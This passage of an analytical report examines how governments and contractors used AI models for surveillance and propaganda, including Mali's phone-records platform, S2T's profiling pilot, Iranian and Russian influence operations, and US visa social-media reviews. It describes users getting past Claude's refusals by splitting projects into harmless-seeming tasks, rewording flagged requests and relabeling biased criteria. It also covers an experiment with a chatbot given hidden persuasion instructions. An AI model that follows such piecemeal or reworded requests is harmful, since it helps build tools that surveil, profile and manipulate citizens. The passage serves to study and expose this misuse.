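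Another component uses a language model to write an intelligence report on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, and this component originally included a check for one. The check was removed when the component was reclassified as part of a "national pipeline", with the control off by default and no limit on how long the system keeps data. An ANSE officer could then request a report on any number, and the software did not require legal authority.

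While the check was on, an officer without a court order would have had to bypass it, which might have left a trace. Now that it is off by default, officers no longer have to do this, although the law did not change and the setting can presumably be turned on again. Because records are kept indefinitely, officers can also search years of past data on someone who only becomes interesting later.

It is not clear who wanted the check removed. Anthropic writes that it was removed "at the operator's request", but it uses "operator" both for people who run surveillance operations and for phone companies. The request could have come from the ANSE, the consultant or, less plausibly, one of the mobile networks. If it came from the ANSE, an intelligence service asked a contractor to remove a legal safeguard from the agency's own software. The agency may instead have accepted the software as delivered,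 if the request was the consultant's.

Anthropic's descriptions of Claude's role are not fully consistent either. In one passage, the consultant directs Claude to generate the reports on phone numbers. Elsewhere, Claude only designs the software, and the platform runs entirely on local models. Most likely, Claude wrote the component that produces the reports, and a model on the ANSE's side writes them.

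Banning the account did not stop the platform, because the platform no longer needed Claude once the consultant had saved the code and installed it in Mali. When an officer enters a phone number, the program retrieves the records and passes them to a language model on the premises, which writes the report. None of this goes through Anthropic, so the company cannot shut it off.

Software for a phone network needs repairs and updates, and because of the ban, the consultant now has to make them without Claude or find another coding assistant. *Le Mali a utilisé l’IA Claude pour espionner ses citoyens* (2026), an editorial in the African technology outlet AfriqueITNews, describes AI companies as dizzyingly powerless when states misuse their tools. That description is fair for the finished system, but less so for future versions, which may take longer to build.

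Anthropic presents local models as part of Mali's Lakana 360 platform itself, though Sabin's statement that the government "ultimately" deployed it locally with other models could suggest that it switched after losing Claude. On Anthropic's account, a quicker ban could have disrupted Lakana 360 only while the consultant was still writing it, whereas a ban can disrupt a system that runs on Claude at any time.

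There is much better evidence for the design of Lakana 360 than for its performance. Anthropic saw only the development work, and it does not explain how it knows that the agency deployed the platform. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026, from the news agency AFP), The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) and AfriqueITNews all repeat the report's findings on Mali without evidence from inside the country. Intercepting voice calls nationwide also takes equipment and access to the networks, which code alone does not provide. The consultant's system may handle all 25 million SIM cards, or it may so far have processed only a small share of them.

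Anthropic points out that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society, which is evidence of what such a system could lead to. It does not connect any arrest to Lakana 360. The case does show how little engineering labour a state may now need to build such a system. The Malian state already had authority over its phone companies, and one consultant with a Claude subscription supplied most of the programming.

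### S2T's pilot in the Gulf

A state without programmers can also buy surveillance tools from a company. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Anthropic attributes the activity, which it calls GTG-54009, to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace or someone acting on its behalf. S2T appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools.

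The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leanings and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for every answer. The platform also recorded where members of the diaspora were and whether they supported or opposed the government. Its reports were in formal Arabic and looked like official government documents. They broke down sentiment by Gulf nationality and included recommended messages to counter unwelcome views.

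The language and format suggest that S2T hoped to sell to governments in the Gulf, though Anthropic names no customer. Such a government could have used the platform to sort Iranians by their politics, which would be foreign intelligence. It could also have used it to measure the mood of its own citizens and draft replies to them, which would be closer to China's public opinion monitoring. A buyer could decide between these uses later.

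This is the only one of the three cases with substantial outside evidence, because journalists had investigated S2T three years earlier. *When your “friends” spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023), an investigation for the journalism network Forbidden Stories, described a confidential 93-page brochure that hackers had taken from the Colombian military along with more than 500,000 other documents. The company's name was not prominent enough in the brochure to settle who made it, so the reporters traced it to S2T by matching its graphics and technical terms with those on the company's website. S2T did not respond to their questions.

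The brochure promoted more than the collection of public posts. In a covering letter to Colombian military intelligence, S2T listed "anti-government activists" alongside terrorists and cyber criminals as groups its tools could help to fight. Its own examples included student protests in India in 2020. The pilot on Claude matches the early part of what the brochure offered:

| Stage | S2T's brochure, as described by Rueckert | The pilot that Anthropic found |
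|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Social media, advertising data from phones, faces in video | Social media posts |
| Choosing targets | Start from a "database of known activists" and look for more people | Sort users by place, politics and six demographic groups |
| Fake accounts | Befriend targets, enter closed groups and spread talking points | Posts for invented people in four languages, and more than 255 account names |
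| Breaking into phones | Automated messages that install spyware | No evidence of this |

Anthropic says its findings independently corroborate the earlier investigation. They do corroborate the sorting of people and the invented personas, since Anthropic observed both on its own service. Anthropic also suggests that the personas' posts, written in Persian, Arabic, English and German from both sides of Iranian politics, might have made fake accounts credible enough to gain targets' trust. This interpretation fits the brochure but also relies on it, so it is not separate evidence that the brochure was accurate.

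The 255 accounts might also have been meant as invented examples for training another program. Anthropic first describes them as a stock of fake accounts for later deployment, and then, in its list of indicators, as names placed in a "synthetic training corpus". If training was the main purpose, S2T may have been using Claude to help train its own classifier, which could eventually have sorted real users without Claude. The accounts could have served both purposes, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used them in an operation.

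There is also no evidence that S2T's pilot harmed anyone, because Anthropic stopped it before the later stages. This is the main practical difference from Mali. S2T still needed Claude to classify posts when it lost the account, but it may have carried on with another model. The company had been advertising AI tools since at least March 2022, when Colombian analysts emailed its brochure to each other.

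Rueckert identified earlier S2T clients in Singapore and Israel and a probable one in Bangladesh, the military intelligence agency DGFI. Trade data indicated that an S2T subsidiary had sent the agency a shipment around the end of 2021. S2T may also have had customers in Turkey, Sri Lanka, India and Malaysia. It is unknown whether Colombia bought the product, but its military intelligence had already used another company's monitoring tool against dozens of journalists in 2018 and 2019. After learning that the military had profiled them, some reporters at one Colombian outlet stopped posting on social media or signing their articles, and others left journalism.

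### Writing the software and judging the person

Suppose a user asks Claude whether a named schoolteacher is hostile to the government, where her relatives live and what might be used to pressure her. The purpose of that request is almost explicit. Now suppose another user asks for a web page that displays an ID number, a criminal record and a list of social media accounts from a database. That request could come from a court, a fraud-checking company or an Iranian security unit, and the code would be much the same for all three.

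Part of the reason is that programmers can build software without data on real people. They can test a case-management system with invented names and load the real ones later, on a machine the provider never sees. But someone who asks the model for a file on the schoolteacher has to identify her.

The functions also have ordinary uses. Banks recognise customers by their voices, and phone companies analyse call records to detect fraud. In Mali, even removing the court-order check may have looked like a routine change to a default setting. The change was serious because the setting controlled access to the records of a whole country.

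A user can make the purpose even harder to see by dividing the work. In GTG-30006, another case from Iran, Anthropic found a user developing spyware and fake login pages aimed at people inside the country. Some of the pages posed as tools for bypassing censorship. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious direct requests. But the user had also split projects into web-development tasks that were harmless on their own, and the safeguards worked less consistently when those tasks came in later, smaller sessions. Anthropic does not say that this user worked for the state.

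The problem also arises outside coding. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to obtain goods for Russian government and defence customers, and each request for a price quote or a supplier's name looked mundane. Concealment is easier with code, though, because programmers normally divide large projects into small tasks, so a user with something to hide looks like any other careful engineer.

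The purpose of these systems was often visible in the project as a whole, even where a single request did not reveal it. A programming assistant often sees more than one request, and it may read a whole project, including the names of files and database fields. A field for a person's beliefs next to an "action" tab reveals a good deal about Arman's purpose, and a system that covers every mobile network in Mali is unlikely to be a phone company's billing software. Anthropic worked out what both systems were for largely from what the users gave Claude and asked it to write.

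Ambiguity also does not excuse every request that got through. A fake page for collecting national ID details looks suspicious whoever the customer is, and so does a prayer-times tool that secretly collects identities. Anthropic does not say how the Qom unit worded these requests, so the unit may have hidden the deception by asking for the parts separately. If it asked openly, Claude failed to recognise a fairly obvious deception.

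It is also hard to separate building from analysing. Claude refused explicit profiling for the Iranian units, but one of them still obtained a list of 39 accounts, possibly because network analysis is a standard statistical task in which names appear only in the results. S2T asked directly for the politics of people who had written posts, which is profiling by any ordinary definition, and Anthropic mentions no refusals in that case. Claude's refusals may have depended as much on how a request was phrased as on what the user would get from it.

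A single mistake by Claude can also do more damage when it writes a program that produces files on people than when it writes one file itself. A user who wants another file from Claude has to come back, which gives Claude another chance to refuse and Anthropic another chance to notice, but a user with a working program does not need to return. In Mali, the consultant needed Claude's help with the report component only until it worked, and the ANSE can now run it on any phone number in the country.

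## Propaganda aimed at a country's own public

Iranian officials used Claude for propaganda as well as surveillance. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations, meaning attempts to manipulate public discussion, usually while hiding who is behind them. Four promoted a government to its own people, in Iran, the Central African Republic, Malaysia and Kenya. The evidence that the government itself was responsible is strong only for Iran.

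### Iran's propaganda offices

The Iranian case, GTG-34001, involved three accounts, and Anthropic links each to a different state propaganda body. One user worked in or for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, part of the culture ministry, and mostly planned campaigns abroad. Another belonged to a "cognitive warfare" command room that the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a north-eastern province, ran from a seminary in Mashhad. Anthropic links the third account to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization.

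Claude is not available in Iran, so the users hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly named their institutions and jobs while talking to Claude. Some of their documents carried official branding. Anthropic found public sources that confirmed the roles of the command room's leaders and the link to the Bina official. The users had little reason to lie to a chatbot about their employers, and the branding and public sources support what they said. Anthropic is the only source for what they did with Claude.

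The clearest example of work aimed at Iranians is in Mashhad, where the command room's leaders ran a "content factory" called Manjanegh ("Catapult") with dozens of activists in several provinces. The activists rewrote public reports from Iran's security services in the voices of personas with no visible connection to those services. The operation then paid to spread the results through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms, including some tied to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that protects the regime. Anthropic found IRGC-aligned channels posting the operation's content on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app. A reader who distrusts the security services may believe the same claim from someone who seems to be an ordinary citizen.

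Much of what Claude produced for the three users was internal paperwork. It wrote manuals for running operations, sets of personas, schedules for spreading posts and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. The users connected the work with *jihad al-tabyin*, or "explanatory jihad", a state doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious and strategic duty. The Bina official also had Claude write messages in the voice of an IRGC spokesperson. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the operation attributed false claims to Western research institutions such as RAND and Brookings.

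Some of the material attacked the Bahá'í, a religious minority that the Iranian state persecutes. The users also compiled databases of targets, naming Iranian opposition figures and international officials. Anthropic does not say how the users meant to use these names, and it reports no link to Arman, the case-file system of Iran's security units. The users may have needed the databases only to choose whom to attack in posts. Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case.

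### A Russian-run radio station in Bangui

In the Central African Republic, a foreign state was promoting the local government. Anthropic traced GTG-04001 to a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, who produced daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. Anthropic links this user to Politology, the influence branch of the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group. Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken control of Politology in late 2023. The research project All Eyes on Wagner had reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The project also gave Anthropic the tip that started its investigation and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

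The user supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, briefings and posts that read as if a Central African journalist had written them. The user also told Claude to avoid formatting habits that make text look AI-generated. Most of the activity Anthropic sampled favoured the country's government and Wagner, and attacked France and the opposition. To get this content onto the national broadcaster as well, the operation gave places on SputnikPro, a Russian state media training programme for foreign journalists, in exchange for airtime.

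Claude also helped the user manage the station's staff. It drew up a scoring system for articles, a procedure for dismissing people after three strikes, and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The user then scored articles with this system and asked Claude which employees to keep. When Claude pointed out that the scores had a political weighting, the user kept the weighting but gave it a neutral name. The scoring system may have had a more lasting effect than any one script, because journalists who know that loyalty counts towards their score will tend to write loyal stories without being told to.

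It is unclear how far the Central African government took part. Two facts suggest cooperation: the user prepared several texts for the presidency's spokesperson, and the national broadcaster carried the station's material. But the user also forged documents from the defence ministry and the gendarmerie, when a full partner could have asked for real ones. The forgeries used original design files, so someone had supplied or stolen official templates. The government clearly benefited, but Anthropic shows only that Russia directed the work.

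The operation also kept updating information on opposition politicians. In its most aggressive request, the user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to stories that relied on anonymous sources.

### An Istanbul company and Malaysia's prime minister

The operator in the Malaysian case was apparently a business. Anthropic found what it calls clear links between GTG-84005 and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to an election platform. The platform was billed as a defense against disinformation, but its documents advertised a "military-grade" system for political operations.

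The user built the platform with Claude Code and loaded it with census data, election results and millions of voter records. The platform profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies and searched for divisions over race, religion and royalty, among the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics. It also managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. Each behaved like a normal account for a while before the operators used it, and kept changing its internet address to avoid detection. The plan for targeting voters was far more ambitious than the means of reaching them, since an even split would have given each constituency only four or five accounts.

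The operators of a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse used Claude to rewrite real Malaysian reporting, which they published under invented bylines. They also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media without attribution, and produced intelligence dossiers with made-up allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation and refused some requests, but the user negotiated milder wording and continued.

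Several details suggest a link to the government. One request was for a million artificial views on Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's account, and the platform's dashboard recorded millions of views and other interactions for a senior official. The operators also sought a contract with the national communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. According to *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası*, an article on the Turkish news site 12punto, Anthropic found no evidence that Anwar, his party or the government had ordered the work, and did not know who had paid for it. The client may have been a supporter, or the company might have promoted Anwar without being asked, to show a potential customer what the platform could do.

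The company and the regulator have both issued denials, but neither settles much. 12punto reports that the company, which it calls BBS Teknoloji, rejected the accusations, which it would have reason to do whether or not they were true. *Laporan Anthropic* (Haizan, 2026) reports that the regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), said the activities were outside its mandate and that it had no part in them. That could be true even if the company had tried and failed to sell it something.

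Politicians soon called for a joint investigation, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). The MCMC took up the case but had made no progress by 23 November, when the deputy communications minister told parliament that it was still waiting for Anthropic to reply (Morden, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*, 2026). An opposition member complained that the minister had given the same answer on 11 November.

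Anthropic may well hold evidence that nobody else has, such as details of the account. But the MCMC can search its own correspondence for a sales pitch from the operators, and investigators could follow up the domains, hosting addresses and fake accounts listed in Anthropic's report without the company's help. The MCMC is also an awkward choice to lead the investigation, because the operators wanted it as a customer.

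### Fifty posts at a time in Kenya

The Kenyan case, GTG-54004, has the weakest link to a government. A single user had Claude produce political tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The user often supplied 50 drafts that already contained the political message and asked Claude to make them sound more human. In several sessions, Claude also packaged the tweets with a tool for copying them all at once.

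The user ran both the political campaign and a marketing business, and either may have been the main activity. The user promoted Kenyan shops with the same template, including a link in every fifth post. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement, but considers the campaign plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition because of its tone and hashtags. Those are weak evidence, since someone who sells the same service to retailers might write for any politician who pays. OpenAI provided the tip in this case after noticing repeat offenders on its own service.

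### Why radio reached people and fake accounts did not

Anthropic rates each operation on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far an operation spread. Category One means the operation stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

| Country | Main means of distribution | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | FM radio, local news outlets, Telegram | 4 |
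| Iran | Iranian messaging apps, paid channels, foreign social media | 3 |
| Malaysia | Fake X accounts, a fake news site | 2 |
| Kenya | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |

Propaganda on a radio station reaches an audience that already exists. Listeners may have tuned in for music or the weather, and they hear the political item because it comes next. State outlets, whose text also ends up in chatbots' training data, have built such audiences over years. The Iranian operation got some of the same benefit by paying for space on channels people already followed.

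A new fake account has no followers. Its operators can have other fake accounts like and repost its messages, but this raises the engagement figures without adding readers. If the account becomes too active, the platform may notice and remove it. Claude can write another 50 posts in seconds, but the account will still lack readers. A French advertising agency described in Anthropic's report published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and most of those Anthropic examined drew little response. The Chinese police official's unit also got little response to its tens of thousands of posts on Western platforms.

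Easily produced text is therefore most useful to whoever already controls a means of distribution, which usually favours governments over their opponents. Opposition groups used the same methods. A supporter of Bangladesh's ousted Awami League had Claude write batches of fake news for rural viewers, and people linked to the exiled Iranian group MEK had it impersonate a real activist in conversations with his contacts.

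The ratings are only a rough guide. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three even though it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos, but it put the Malaysian one in Category Two for much the same reason. It gives no listening figures for Radio Lengo Songo. Anthropic also tends to catch operations while they are still being built, so some may not have had time to find an audience. Malaysia Pulse's operators registered its domain in May 2026, only four months before Anthropic published its report.

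### How far chatbots change political views

People who hear propaganda do not necessarily believe it, and the Breakout Scale does not measure whether they do. Experiments can measure belief, though most recent ones test conversations with a chatbot rather than posts or broadcasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it as much as 27 per cent more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual had less effect. The training and instructions that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate, which would be less of a drawback for a propaganda office than for a campaigner who cares about accuracy.

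Participants in such studies usually have to discuss politics with the chatbot. To find out what happens when they don't, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

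- One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- A control group used the chatbot without those instructions.
- The remaining group also used the unmodified chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

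Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no shift.

The hidden arguments rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story and suggested questions to everyone's version of the chatbot. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never encountered it. Being in that group raised a person's chance of meeting the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on the people it reached was roughly:

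0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

If everyone had encountered the argument and responded in the same way, the overall effect would only have doubled, to about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also weaker. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing probably explains some of the remaining gap. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but people in the hidden group might have seen their last argument weeks before. In a separate test in the same study, a chatbot made people more positive about social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later.

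Low exposure limited this experiment much as it limited the fake accounts, since a persuasive message has no effect on people who never see it. But a government can put a message on the radio every day, or train its own model to be persuasive, which Velez and colleagues did not do. People in the hidden group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. An American company would lose customers that way, but a government is less likely to lose users if it blocks the alternatives.

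Neither study tested anything like Kenya's batches of tweets or Malaysia's fake views, which may be effective without changing anyone's opinion of a policy. A million artificial views contain no argument, but they could make a prime minister look more popular than he is.

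## How democratic governments read public opinion with AI

Elected governments also use language models to learn what the public thinks. Some of this work is hard to object to, such as counting the arguments in replies people have sent to a ministry. But British and American agencies also collect online posts that people did not send to them, and the US government has used such posts to decide which foreigners may stay in the country.

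### Sorting replies to a consultation

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 replies. Officials or contractors read them all and count how often each argument comes up. Consult, a tool from the government's Incubator for AI, does part of this reading. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested their incubator's tool on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The work runs through four steps:

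1. Software looks for common topics in all the replies to a question and proposes a list of themes. This step uses topic modelling, a technique for finding groups of texts on similar subjects.
2. Officials who know the policy merge, split and rename themes until they approve the list.
3. A language model matches each reply to one or more of the approved themes, or labels it "Other" or "No Reason Given".
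4. Officials check the labels and correct them.

Six officials divided the Scottish replies between them and took a median of 23 seconds to check each one. They left Consult's labels unchanged for 60 per cent of replies. To give credit for partial matches, Makinson and colleagues also calculated an F1 score for each reply. It combines recall (the share of the official's themes that Consult had found) with precision (the share of Consult's themes that the official accepted):

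F1 = 2 ÷ (1/recall + 1/precision)

If Consult found only theme A and the official chose themes A and C, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The average F1 was 0.76. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 when compared with each other.

Consult's score of 0.76 is probably too high, because the officials saw its labels before choosing their own. A busy official may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, tested a similar tool in this way but also ran a blind comparison with human analysis, which is a better check.

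Officials' corrections moved themes by about one place in the rankings on average. On one question, Consult put theme A first with 318 replies and theme B second with 277, but after the corrections B led with 329 and A had 250. Makinson and colleagues consider the overall effect on the rankings negligible. That is fair if policymakers look at all the leading themes, but on this question the corrections changed which argument a minister would quote as the most common.

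Consult was much worse at noticing an argument that was missing from the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". Consult could therefore have recorded a person with an unusual argument as having given none, which matters because one purpose of a consultation is to hear things that officials did not expect. However, some of the officials' corrections were themselves mistakes, and the officials later felt that Consult's original, longer list had covered most of the missing themes.

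Consult sorted a larger set of responses for a review of the water industry. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. If 22 hours is the total for all the experts, they averaged less than two seconds per response, so they must have checked only some of them.

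The government also announced that Consult had agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to find a match. A tool that independently agreed with each group 55 per cent of the time would match at least one of them in about 80 per cent of cases (1 − 0.45² ≈ 0.80). The F1 scores are a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. Unless the experts saw its labels first, Consult seems to have agreed with the groups at least as well as they agreed with each other.

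### British monitoring of social media

The British government's National Security Online Information Team, formerly the Counter Disinformation Unit, looks for false or manipulated content on social media. Ministers say it defends against foreign interference and threats to public safety, and that it follows narratives rather than individuals. Civil liberties campaigners object that it has recorded lawful criticism of the government, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. Powerbase's wiki entry on the team lists a *Telegraph* report that the government brought it in to monitor social media during the riots of August 2024.

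The ministers and the campaigners could both be right, because the team can't follow a narrative without collecting posts that individual people wrote. It matters more whether the team keeps those people's names and whom it gives them to. It is unclear whether the team uses a language model, an older classifier or mainly human readers.

British police also follow social media for signs of disorder. In July 2025 the policing minister told members of parliament about a new national police team for this work, and opposition politicians accused the government of policing opinions. The police have a good argument for reading public posts, because false online claims about a murder suspect helped start the 2024 riots. That argument is stronger for a post about attacking a particular building than for measuring how a town feels about immigration, since most of the people measured will never break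 a law. It is also unclear what software the police use for this work.

### American reviews of visa holders' posts

Much more detail is available about American practice because several groups have sued the government. UAW, CWA and AFT's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) was filed by three labour unions with many foreign members at universities. They want to stop the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from searching for opinions the government dislikes in the online posts of foreigners who live legally in the United States. A complaint gives only one side's case, but this one cites officials' sworn testimony, diplomatic cables and contract records.

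In March 2025 Axios reported on "Catch and Revoke", a State Department programme that included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. According to a Brookings report quoted in *The Trump Administration's Increased Use of Social Media Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that month that at least 300 visas had been revoked. Rubio declined to explain how officials identified people, "because obviously we're looking for more people".

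Officials have since described part of the process under oath, and that part sounds like manual work. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that carries out deportations, set up a "Tiger Team" of analysts and gave it the names of thousands of people. The analysts searched public posts and other sources and wrote reports, some of which went to the State Department. Officials there could revoke a person's visa or find that the person's presence might harm US foreign policy. Either decision let ICE arrest the person and begin deportation proceedings. In their report on Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, the analysts concluded that he "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The State Department revoked his visa, and agents arrested him outside his home.

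An ICE official testified that the work was too much for a normal unit, and the agency drew analysts from several units. If a language model had done most of the reading and writing, ICE would probably have needed fewer people.

Both departments also buy software for searching social media. The complaint lists the following products, among others, and takes the descriptions mostly from the sellers:

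| Product | Federal customers | What it is supposed to do |
|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | State Department, ICE | Search data from social media, chat rooms and forums |
| ONYX | ICE, border and transport security agencies | Track changes in a person's sentiment and emotion, and rate the person's "risk" |
| Babel X | State Department, DHS | Keep searching for new material about a person |
| Tangles | ICE | Identify faces, analyse the sentiment of posts and put accounts on a watch list |
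| Zignal Labs | ICE | Analyse more than 8 billion posts a day |

Sentiment analysis predates today's language models, and these descriptions do not make clear what kind of model each product uses. UAW, CWA and AFT allege that the government is using "these or other similar" technologies to look for disfavoured views, which suggests that they could not establish which ones. The AI in the visa reviews is therefore best treated as unknown. A general-purpose assistant could do much of the same work. Surveillance of Americans became a central issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

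The government's numbers are also hard to reconcile with its ambitions. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that handles green cards and citizenship, completed 12,502 individual social media checks for "anti-American" views in the 2025 fiscal year. That is about 50 per working day, which a small staff could do by hand. In August 2025, however, the State Department said that all 55 million visa holders were subject to "continuous vetting". If this vetting covers everyone's posts, software must be doing nearly all of it, because officials can't read that many accounts. But it may consist mostly of checks against other government records.

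In March 2026 USCIS told its officers to treat a history of supporting anti-American views as "overwhelmingly negative" when deciding on green cards. Its examples of unacceptable activity included a post of a map on which "Palestine" replaced the name of Israel. Broad categories like this one and China's ban on creating "ethnic division" are easy to put into an AI prompt, though there is no evidence that USCIS has done so.

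People may change what they post without knowing how the reviews work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents the unions, reports that among autoworkers' union members who answered a survey, over 60 per cent of those who knew of the monitoring had changed their social media activity. Among non-US citizens, it was over 80 per cent. The figures for the communications workers' union were about half as high. The unions had an interest in the result, and worried members were probably more likely to answer. But if even a small share of foreign residents do the same, the government will also learn less from their posts, as Yang argued about repression in China.

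### What judges have ruled

Judges have so far concentrated on whether the government punished people for their opinions, rather than on the software it used:

- In September 2025, after the trial at which officials described the Tiger Team, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech, by targeting foreigners for pro-Palestinian views.
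- In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, the judge allowed the *Stanford Daily*, a student newspaper, and two foreign students to continue a case about speech and visas.
- In July 2026 Judge James Boasberg paused a State Department policy of denying or revoking visas over work such as fact-checking and content moderation, according to EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers*. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* adds that he thought the challengers were likely to show that it unlawfully targeted protected viewpoints.
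- On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the unions' case go forward, as EFF (2026) announced. The U.S. government (2026) had argued that the order the unions want would interfere with the administration of the immigration laws.

Only the first of these rulings came after a trial. Hellerstein's decision lets the unions try to prove their claims about AI, but they have not yet done so.

### Protesters, journalists and a warning about the future

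Federal monitoring of protest also covers citizens, and it predates the present administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) recounts that in March 2021 the US Postal Service used AI-enabled tools to follow posts about protests against lockdowns and 5G phone networks on Parler and Telegram, two platforms popular with the American right. ChatGPT did not exist then, so the tools were probably older classifiers. In 2025 ICE asked contractors for AI that would sort social media sentiment into positive, neutral and negative, which an older classifier can also do. The request does not show what ICE used or whose posts it read.

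The evidence about journalists is weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists them among the people under AI monitoring, but links only to a State Department announcement about screening visa applicants, which covers some foreign journalists at most.

*We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) opens with an imagined scenario in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that join protesters' private chat groups, so that police know whom to arrest before anyone reaches the street. Ball calls this a "near-future hypothetical", so it is not evidence that the FBI has done it. He argues that the technology already exists, which is plausible, since years ago the surveillance vendor S2T advertised fake accounts that could enter closed groups. Ball also points out that American intelligence agencies once collected far more data than they could analyse. Language models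 could remove that limit, which has accidentally given people some protection until now.

### What separates consultation from surveillance

Consult and a review of visa holders' posts could use nearly the same technique, in which software labels what somebody wrote. Consult keeps the labels for each reply, so it could probably list a policy's opponents if the replies included names. The important differences are how officials get the text and what they do with the result.

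People who answer a consultation want officials to read their views, while people who post about Gaza are usually writing for other readers. The difference is less clear when a government makes people give it access to their posts. The US State Department tells student visa applicants to make their social media profiles public, and a 2025 cable about applicants going to Harvard told officers to consider whether a private account showed evasiveness. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the unions consider the demand for public profiles a violation of privacy. In February 2026 the government also approved a plan to collect the account names of more than three million people a year on immigration forms, including some US citizens who sponsor an application.

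Consult produces totals, while the Tiger Team produced reports on named people. Totals can also serve repression, as when Chinese officials use opinion reports to decide what to suppress, but they do not identify people for the police to arrest. Americans for Responsible Innovation want Congress to ban law enforcement agencies that receive federal money from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations. This would protect people who are not suspected of anything, but it might not have stopped the Tiger Team, which started from a list of names.

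These programs also differ in how they notify people, and notice can intimidate people as well as protect them. A consultation is public from the start, and anyone can inspect Consult's code. People can learn from a general privacy notice, like the one Britain's online information team published in 2024, that monitoring happens, but not whether it has included them. In April 2025, USCIS posted that "EVERYONE should be on notice" and that its vetting "never stops". A foreign student who read this would know that officials were watching, but not which opinions were safe to express.

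Officials generally do not need a court's approval to read public posts, so judges tend to become involved only after the government has acted. Immigration judges ended the deportation cases against two students, Rümeysa Öztürk and Mohsen Mahdawi, because DHS had failed to prove that it could remove them, but agents had already arrested both. Requiring a human to review Öztürk's file would not have helped her, because a human did review it. A State Department official had worried that there was no evidence of antisemitism or support for terrorism in her case, but the department revoked her visa anyway.

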